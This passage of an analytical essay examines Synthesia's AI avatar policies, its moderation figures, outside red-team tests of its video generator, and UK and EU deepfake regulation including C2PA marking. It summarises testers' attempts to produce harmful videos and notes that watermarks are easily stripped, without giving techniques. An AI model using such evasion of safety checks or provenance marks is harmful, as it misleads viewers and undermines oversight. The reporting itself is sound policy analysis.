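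It became even weaker in 2026, when Voica extended the custom avatar category to faces that customers design with AI. Such a face belongs to nobody, so it can't identify the speaker. It might even make a video harder to trace. Graphika connected Wolf News to Synthesia because the presenters were stock avatars that had appeared in other customers' videos. An invented face that only one customer uses can't be matched to other customers' videos.

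Synthesia may intend to keep designed faces out of politics. The 2024 announcement and Diaz-Gomes's guide both refer specifically to Studio and Personal Avatars, which depict real people. But the current Acceptable Use Policy refers only to a "Custom Avatar", and its request for consent from "the individual" makes little sense when no individual exists. Synthesia should say whether a designed face can deliver a political message. If it can, the video should name the customer on screen, which would also help viewers who don't recognise a real employee.

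Synthesia's impersonation policy prohibits posing as another person or organisation, or misrepresenting a connection with one, if this is meant to deceive or likely to mislead. But Synthesia applies the clause only "where such content is produced by non-enterprise Service plans". The terms Synthesia described to Ofcom a few years earlier banned impersonation without exempting enterprise plans.

Other clauses apply to every plan, including enterprise plans, and prohibit fraud, identity theft, phishing, defamation and violations of a person's privacy or publicity rights. A customer who imitated a rival's finance director to steal money would break several of these clauses. The live consent recording would also stop most attempts to copy the director's face.

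The exception matters more for deception that involves neither theft nor a copied face. If an enterprise customer's avatar falsely claimed to represent a local residents' group that supports a new factory, Synthesia could still act under its ban on misinformation, but it would have to make the kind of judgement that Riparbelli found difficult in the Wolf News case.

The policy separately protects labelled training, which already covers workplace role-play, so role-play doesn't justify the exception. The exception also conflicts with the company's broader statement that customers must not use any avatar to impersonate someone. Deleting it would solve both problems with little effect on honest customers.

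### Fewer wrongful rejections

By 2026 Synthesia was also worried about blocking too much. Voica said in April that the company had deliberately made its first automated filters strict, and that they had blocked legitimate work as a result. The company was now using outside suppliers to reduce these errors. Previously, when a video failed a check, customers risked losing access to the whole video and its earlier versions. They can now edit a rejected video and resubmit it.

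The partnership with Cinder, which makes moderation software, followed in June. Until then, Synthesia had built all its moderation tools in-house. Cinder's classifiers check scripts before rendering, and an AI agent gathers context and rechecks each automated decision. The agent passes a case to a human moderator only if it needs judgement, and the moderators' decisions help retrain the system. The classifiers support more than 100 languages, according to The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026).

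Synthesia's own figures show why it wanted help:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked automatically | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Items removed automatically | 314,403 | 841,957 |
| Items reviewed by people | 792,586 | 441,086 (382,792 elsewhere in the same announcement) |
| Items removed by people | 138,692 | 70,272 |
| Appeals | more than 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 21.5% | about 31% |

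Software removed about 4.8% of what it checked in 2024 and 7.3% in 2025. The rate may have risen because customers attempted more forbidden videos or because the filters became stricter. Voica considers the 2025 appeal results normal for a system that catches real violations and corrects its mistakes. Yet the share of appeals that succeeded rose by almost half in a year, which suggests that wrongful rejections were a growing problem. Appeals also amounted to little more than 1% of removals, probably because many customers just rewrote the script, so the results don't measure how often the filters were wrong in cases nobody appealed.

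Letting people correct an honest mistake is fairer than taking away their work, but it weakens a deterrent that Voica praised in 2024. He argued that submitting dozens of variations of a forbidden video would take an abuser time and money. Real-time warnings and editable rejections reduce both for each attempt. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether Synthesia notices persistent offenders. It closed 787 accounts for repeated violations in 2025 but did not report how many attempts it allowed before closing them.

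### What outside testers found

Synthesia commissioned its first external test in 2024. Two testers from Risky Business Solutions, one a former National Security Agency analyst and the other a former US Air Force influence operations specialist, spent a month trying to produce harmful videos. According to Voica, Synthesia stopped every attempt to make polarising, news-like content and dubious cryptocurrency promotions. One video containing false claims about Covid-19 got through. The software had flagged it correctly, but a human moderator approved it by mistake. The testers then concentrated on that area and got no more harmful videos past the checks.

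That error casts some doubt on the usual assumption that people will catch what software misses. It may be some reason to add a second automated check, provided that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

That October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a larger exercise near Washington with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Humane Intelligence chose 30 testers from about 500 participants in an earlier round. The testers tried to make avatars of people who had not consented, and to produce videos in six forbidden categories, including hate, fraud and political content.

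The testers made more than 40 attempts to create avatars, and Synthesia blocked all the unauthorised ones, according to its head of security, Martin Tschammer. The total includes permitted avatars the testers made of themselves, so there were fewer attempted deepfakes. The testers also made more than 75 attempts at harmful videos. Synthesia missed one, which contained potentially confusing medical information about sunlight and cancer.

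One miss in 75 is a good result, and a huge improvement on a system that had let through videos praising a military government. But if Synthesia missed the same share of violations in 2025, its 841,957 automatic removals would imply that more than 11,000 forbidden videos got through. This is only a rough illustration, because it is based on a single miss and specialists try harder than ordinary customers. Tschammer also did not say which subscription plans the testers used, so we can learn little from the exercise about the extra freedom that enterprise customers have.

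Both 2024 tests predate the effort to reduce wrongful rejections. More recently, the Belgian public broadcaster RTBF compared AI video tools for *IA, la fabrique à arnaques* ("AI, the scam factory"), an investigation broadcast in spring 2026. Voica reports that Synthesia refused to make non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist and xenophobic material, and cryptocurrency scams, while several competitors made all of them.

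These refusals are encouraging because Synthesia had let through both propaganda and a cryptocurrency scam three years earlier. The comparison also suggests that competitors could block more than they do. But Voica did not name the competitors or state how many attempts RTBF made with each tool. A few refusals show that Synthesia can recognise an obvious scam, though finding out how often a less obvious one succeeds would take many more attempts.

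## Responsibility: what Synthesia asks of lawmakers

A customer Synthesia turns away can take the same script to a competitor, and RTBF's comparison suggests that several would accept it. Synthesia's own rules can't prevent this, so Riparbelli and Voica have also called for changes in the law. Riparbelli focuses on people who misuse a tool, while Voica also wants to restrict what companies may sell.

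### Riparbelli's case for judging intent

Riparbelli set out his position in *On Regulation of Synthetic Media* (2023), an essay on Synthesia's blog. He may have written it before its stated date of 13 October 2023, because he discusses the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab and the meme app Reface but none of the image generators that became popular in 2022.

He starts with the difficulty of defining a deepfake. A well-known fake video made the US politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk simply by slowing down real footage with ordinary editing software. People also use their phones to remove strangers from family photos, and few would call the result a deepfake. A law aimed at particular algorithms could therefore miss harmful fakes and catch harmless edits.

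Riparbelli then argues that intent makes the use of a technology malicious, and that the crimes are old. People forged letters long before they could clone voices. He concludes that governments should update existing laws on harassment, discrimination, fraud and election interference. He also points to specific gaps, noting that sharing altered nude images of someone was not a crime in the UK when he wrote and that American victims of online harassment needed "deep pockets" to sue.

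He also suggests that courts might impose heavier penalties when an offender has used AI to fake harmful imagery, as they do for crimes motivated by hatred. Companies, he says, should take reasonable steps to prevent misuse, such as moderating content and verifying identities.

The main argument works well for fraud, because California's investors needed protection from both Maxpread's AI-generated chief executive and the other scheme's hired actor. *Synthetic media*, a February 2023 article from the International Bar Association, raises the related concern that regulating the technology could hinder good uses, such as giving a voice to people with impaired speech.

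The two extra recommendations fit less well. A judge couldn't lengthen a sentence for using AI without deciding what counts as AI, the question Riparbelli wanted to keep out of the law. The comparison with hate crime doesn't help, because hatred is a motive and AI is only a means. A company that carelessly lets a fraudster copy someone's face may have no bad intent, so its duty to take precautions needs another basis, such as negligence. Riparbelli doesn't say whether that duty should be legally binding.

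At a London dinner in 2024, he put the point differently, according to TIME: "Let's focus on the things we don't want to happen and regulate around those." This version fits more easily with duties on companies, since a careless product can contribute to a bad outcome whatever its maker intended.

### Does most misuse come from open-source tools?

Riparbelli also claimed, without giving figures, that almost all misuse of deepfake technology came from open-source projects, which he called "almost impossible to regulate", and not from commercial products. If he was right, strict rules for companies like his would do little to reduce misuse.

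By the essay's date, Synthesia's avatars had presented Wolf News and House of News, and *Wired* had linked one to Maxpread. These cases are too few to disprove a claim about almost all misuse, but they make it awkward for Synthesia to publish that claim without evidence.

Sexual images are a better test because the abuse is much more common. Law Gazette reported that advertising for "nudification" services, which use AI to undress the person in a photo, had grown by over 2,400% on major platforms by 2023. The Tech Transparency Project later found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. In the UK government's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool*, Liz Kendall condemned xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because its chatbot still let paying users make sexual images of real people.

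Some of these apps may run on open-source models, so Riparbelli could be right about where much of the technology comes from. But the business behind an app still has to advertise it, collect payments and stay in an app store. Regulators can act at each of those points even if they can do nothing about the underlying code.

### Voica's demand for rules on products

In 2024, Voica proposed keeping cloning products off the market unless they require consent, which would put the duty on the seller. Voica also wanted to hold responsible both the people who use deepfakes for fraud and the companies that release apps without safeguards.

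A country could adopt both men's proposals, using fraud law to punish the user and a separate rule to make the company check who was in the video. Riparbelli's "reasonable steps" already include identity verification.

They differ more on what makes a clone wrong. The language-learning app in Voica's article presumably wanted to sell subscriptions, not to hurt the people whose faces appeared in its advertisements. Prosecutors might show that it had deceived customers, but that wouldn't address the complaint of the people it copied, whereas a consent rule would. Such a rule does require lawmakers to define a technology, as Riparbelli feared, but "a product that makes a recognisable person appear to speak" is much easier to define than AI in general.

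ControlAI, a campaign group, goes further than either of them. It wants legal liability for those who produce deepfake technology, create or enable the content, or help it spread. Its listed supporters include many UK legislators, among them Baroness Owen and Lord Knight of Weymouth.

The difference matters to Synthesia because Voica's example was a company with no consent checks. He didn't discuss what should happen to a company that has checks but makes a mistake, or one whose consenting actors end up in propaganda, and Synthesia is more likely to have to answer for those failures.

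### Consent and motive in UK law

British politicians had a similar argument about sexual deepfakes. In April 2024 the Conservative government proposed to criminalise making one, but only if the maker meant to cause alarm, humiliation or distress. *The regulatory gap in deepfake technology*, a lawyer's article for Howard Kennedy, doubted that victims could prove why someone had made an image, and asked whether the offence should depend on consent instead. The proposal lapsed when the government changed that summer.

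The Labour government promised its own offence. Rebecca Hitchen of the End Violence Against Women Coalition told Big Issue that she was waiting for confirmation that it would depend on consent, not the perpetrator's intent. *Victory for Consent-Based Deepfake Abuse Law* (McGlynn, 2025) recounts that ministers initially wanted proof of specific motives. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, helped Baroness Owen draft amendments that removed this requirement, and the government accepted the principle in February 2025.

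McGlynn had already argued for a new offence in a briefing for Owen's bill, *Criminalising the Creation and Solicitation of Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024). She wrote that leaving the practice unpunished risked normalising sexual activity without consent. That harm doesn't depend on whether a man wanted to humiliate a woman or thought he was joking.

Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to intentionally create a purported intimate image of another adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Penman (2026), in *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'*, notes that a request is an offence even if nobody produces the image. Penman describes the law as UK-wide, but SWGfL, an online safety charity, says this offence applies only in England and Wales. Prosecutors must still show that the accused acted deliberately, but no longer have to show why.

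Parliament passed the offence in June 2025, and ministers took almost eight months to bring it into force. A campaigner quoted in the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* blamed the delay for "real, avoidable harm" and said the government had acted only when the Grok scandal forced it to.

The new offence is closer to Synthesia's own rule on avatars than to Riparbelli's essay. Synthesia refuses to copy a stranger's face, regardless of the customer's reason.

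Synthesia's role in bringing the law about is less clear. In June 2026 Synthesia referred to its "work to prevent non-consensual deepfake image abuse in the UK" without describing it. TIME's 2024 profile of Riparbelli reported that Synthesia had lobbied the government to ban making and sharing sexually explicit deepfakes. The profile also reported that the ban took effect that April, but the offence of making such deepfakes was then only a proposal. Voica has separately described working with #MyImageMyChoice, a campaign that raises awareness of the harm to women and girls.

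Lobbying for a ban was useful. But Riparbelli's comment to TIME that "nobody wants" non-consensual deepfakes doesn't show whether he thought the ban should depend on consent or on motive. McGlynn and Owen had to change the government's mind on that point.

Ministers have also moved towards Voica's idea of regulating products. In January 2026, a minister told Parliament that the government planned to make it an offence for companies to supply software designed to fake intimate pictures of people without their consent (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 14th January 2026*, 2026). SWGfL objected that the ban would cover only apps whose primary purpose was nudification, so a company could avoid it by presenting nudification as one feature among many. IAPP's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee,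 had the same doubt about multi-purpose tools like Grok. Voica's test would avoid this loophole because it depends on a product's safeguards, not its main purpose.

His test would also cover non-intimate deepfakes. The new offence does not protect Loiek, whose clone praised the Russian army, or Torres, whose avatar promoted military rule. Pressure for wider protection continues, and on 30 November 2026, Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) reported a new appeal for action against malicious deepfakes.

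### What Synthesia told Ofcom and the Lords

In 2022 Ofcom asked companies for evidence to help it prepare for online safety regulation, which gave Synthesia an early chance to propose rules for its whole industry. Synthesia replied that it did not share Silicon Valley's idea of the internet as a "public town square" where anything is allowed. It said it screened all content before release, required recorded consent before re-enacting anyone, and intended to add identity checks for customers as it grew.

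Synthesia left 22 of Ofcom's 28 questions blank, including one about which safety features the industry should adopt more widely. It could have used that question to recommend consent checks or screening before release, an obvious opportunity. As a small company, it may not have had time for a long form, but in the response it did submit, it described its own practice and did not ask Ofcom for anything.

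Riparbelli gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 26 November 2024, the month McGlynn wrote her briefing for Owen's bill. The transcript, *Scaling up* (2024), describes an inquiry into how technology companies grow. He talked mostly about Britain's shortage of experienced executives, its cautious early investors and the government grants that had helped Synthesia survive. He wanted less paperwork for grants.

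Near the end, Lord Knight asked where Synthesia got its training data. Riparbelli replied that the company had itself captured all the data behind its current products and had paid everyone involved. In London alone it had filmed hundreds of people in a studio with 82 cameras. But he added that companies can build better products if they train on "all the world's data", and he admitted that he had no political or regulatory answer to the copyright problem.

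He did offer a precedent. Google had scanned huge numbers of books without permission, he said, and the project was so clearly in the public interest that "the rules were changed". But US courts found that Google's scanning was fair use under existing law. The case may help an AI company argue that its training is already legal, but it isn't an example of lawmakers changing the rules for a useful technology.

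Riparbelli also told the committee that Synthesia obtained full consent and moderated content, and that he would like regulation to reflect such efforts. He didn't ask for a new offence or a legal duty on cloning companies. Nobody asked him about deepfakes, so it would be unfair to conclude much from the omission, though he could have raised the subject when the discussion turned to ethics.

### From a voluntary framework to Article 50

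Synthesia has been more specific when helping to write industry rules. It was one of ten launch partners for the Partnership on AI's guidelines on synthetic media in February 2023, alongside Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI, TikTok and WITNESS. More than fifty institutions contributed, according to Synthesia's *Launching a new framework for Responsible Practices for Synthetic media* (2024). The guidelines cover obtaining informed consent, preventing harm and disclosing AI-generated content.

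A year later the partnership published Synthesia's account of how it applied the guidelines, along with accounts from the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok, as Voica (2024) announced in *The Partnership on AI publishes Synthesia's case study on responsible use*. Such case studies let companies compare how they handle difficult decisions. But the guidelines are voluntary, so the Chinese cloning platform that Voica criticised that month could ignore them.

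Article 50 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect. Providers must also ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must disclose deepfakes to viewers. Synthesia is a provider, and its business customers are usually deployers. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI matters for Synthesia's interactive avatars. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*.

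The EU defines a deepfake by its resemblance to real people, places or events and by whether it would falsely appear authentic, regardless of consent. A chief executive's approved avatar could therefore count as a deepfake under the EU definition, even though Synthesia reserves that word for abuse. Synthesia's own description was closer to the EU's in 2022, when it told the regulator Ofcom that deepfakes were media that make people appear to say or do what they did not, and were "not always malicious".

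Riparbelli was scathing about European regulation in UKTN's *Why the UK must not make the EU's AI 'mistakes'* (2024). He described EU politicians as people "who don't know what they're talking about" and predicted that their decisions would cause decades of damage. Less than two years later, Voica endorsed the EU's Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties in Article 50.

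The two positions are compatible, since Riparbelli was attacking EU policy on AI in general and Voica was supporting a code that he had helped to shape. In Synthesia's *Supporting the European Code of Practice on AI-generated content* (2026), Voica reported that the company took part in all three rounds of drafting, giving oral evidence, demonstrating its product to the chairs of both working groups and commenting in detail on each draft. He confirmed the company's "support" for the final version on 12 June but did not mention signing it. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 were due the following month.

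### Marking a video, and removing the mark

Synthesia has chosen C2PA, a standard for provenance data, as the basis for complying with Article 50. Software attaches a cryptographically signed record to the video file. The record states that AI generated the video and includes a digital fingerprint of its content. A fact-checker can then use other software to verify the signature and recalculate the fingerprint, which will not match the recorded one if someone has altered the video.

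This is useful when the record survives, but anyone who films a screen, or uploads the video to a site that strips out the record, creates an unmarked copy. The Venezuelan state broadcaster's viewers would have learned nothing from a record attached to the original House of News file. Even an intact record can't show whether the words are true or whether the person on screen agreed to them.

Skilled users can also manipulate metadata and watermarks to make an authentic image look synthetic, or the reverse, according to Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic media policy*. When Synthesia wrote about the Partnership on AI's guidelines, it described an "eternal cat-and-mouse game" between technical measures and people who want to defeat them. Mati Staniszewski, co-founder of the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, suggested at the conference covered by Fortune (2024) that the industry should also watermark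 real content.

Seeman (2025), in *Deepfakes*, reported similar criticism from a conference panel that included Tony Gatterman, Synthesia's head of commercial legal. The panel noted that watermarks are easy to strip, that bad actors will never label their fakes, and that the AI Act contains no remedies for victims. Seeman did not attribute these points to individual speakers, so they may not be Gatterman's views.

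Other critics think the EU has asked for too much. *Deepfakes*, a collection of posts by Masnick, Beadon and colleagues on the technology blog Techdirt, includes an August 2026 article in which Mike Masnick argues that the AI Act addresses a threat that "never really materialized". His main example is the watermarking of AI-written text, which he expects to burden mostly people who use the tools properly. The panel's point about bad actors partly supports him. Marking mainly helps honest companies avoid misleading people, which is worthwhile but does much less to stop propaganda.

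### The concessions Synthesia welcomed

Voica praised three features of the final Code. The first is lighter treatment for businesses' informational videos, which he says circulate very differently from content on consumer social media. This is reasonable for a warehouse safety course that only employees will watch, but Maxpread's video also appeared to be a business informing investors. Synthesia can't know where a customer will post a video, so it would be safer to relax only the visible label and keep the hidden mark on every video. Voica promised marks on "relevant videos", so it is unclear whether Synthesia will mark them all.

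The Code also adjusts some requirements to a startup's stage and resources, including the duty to provide a tool for detecting the startup's marks. Relaxing that duty may matter little when a company uses an open standard like C2PA, because outsiders can read the record with existing software. It matters more when a company relies on its own invisible watermark, which others may be unable to detect without the company's help. A small company's fake can be just as convincing as a large one's. A company of Synthesia's size would have a weak claim to this concession, and Voica did not ask for it.

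Finally, the Code spreads responsibility for effective marking across model developers, deployers and distribution platforms. Voica considers this "the only model that works in practice" because no company controls the whole chain. He is right about the technology, since Synthesia can attach a record to a file but can't make a social network preserve it. But each company can blame another when a mark disappears, so regulators will need to establish who removed it and who should have checked.

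Even a successful investigation of that kind might not help the person in the video, and some countries have started to address this. Seeman reports that Italy has made it a crime to distribute non-consensual deepfakes, and that Denmark was considering enforceable rights over a person's likeness, modelled on copyright. The Danish government has since introduced a bill, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Such a right would suit someone like Loiek, who never agreed to be copied, but Torres might find it harder to use because he had signed a contract.
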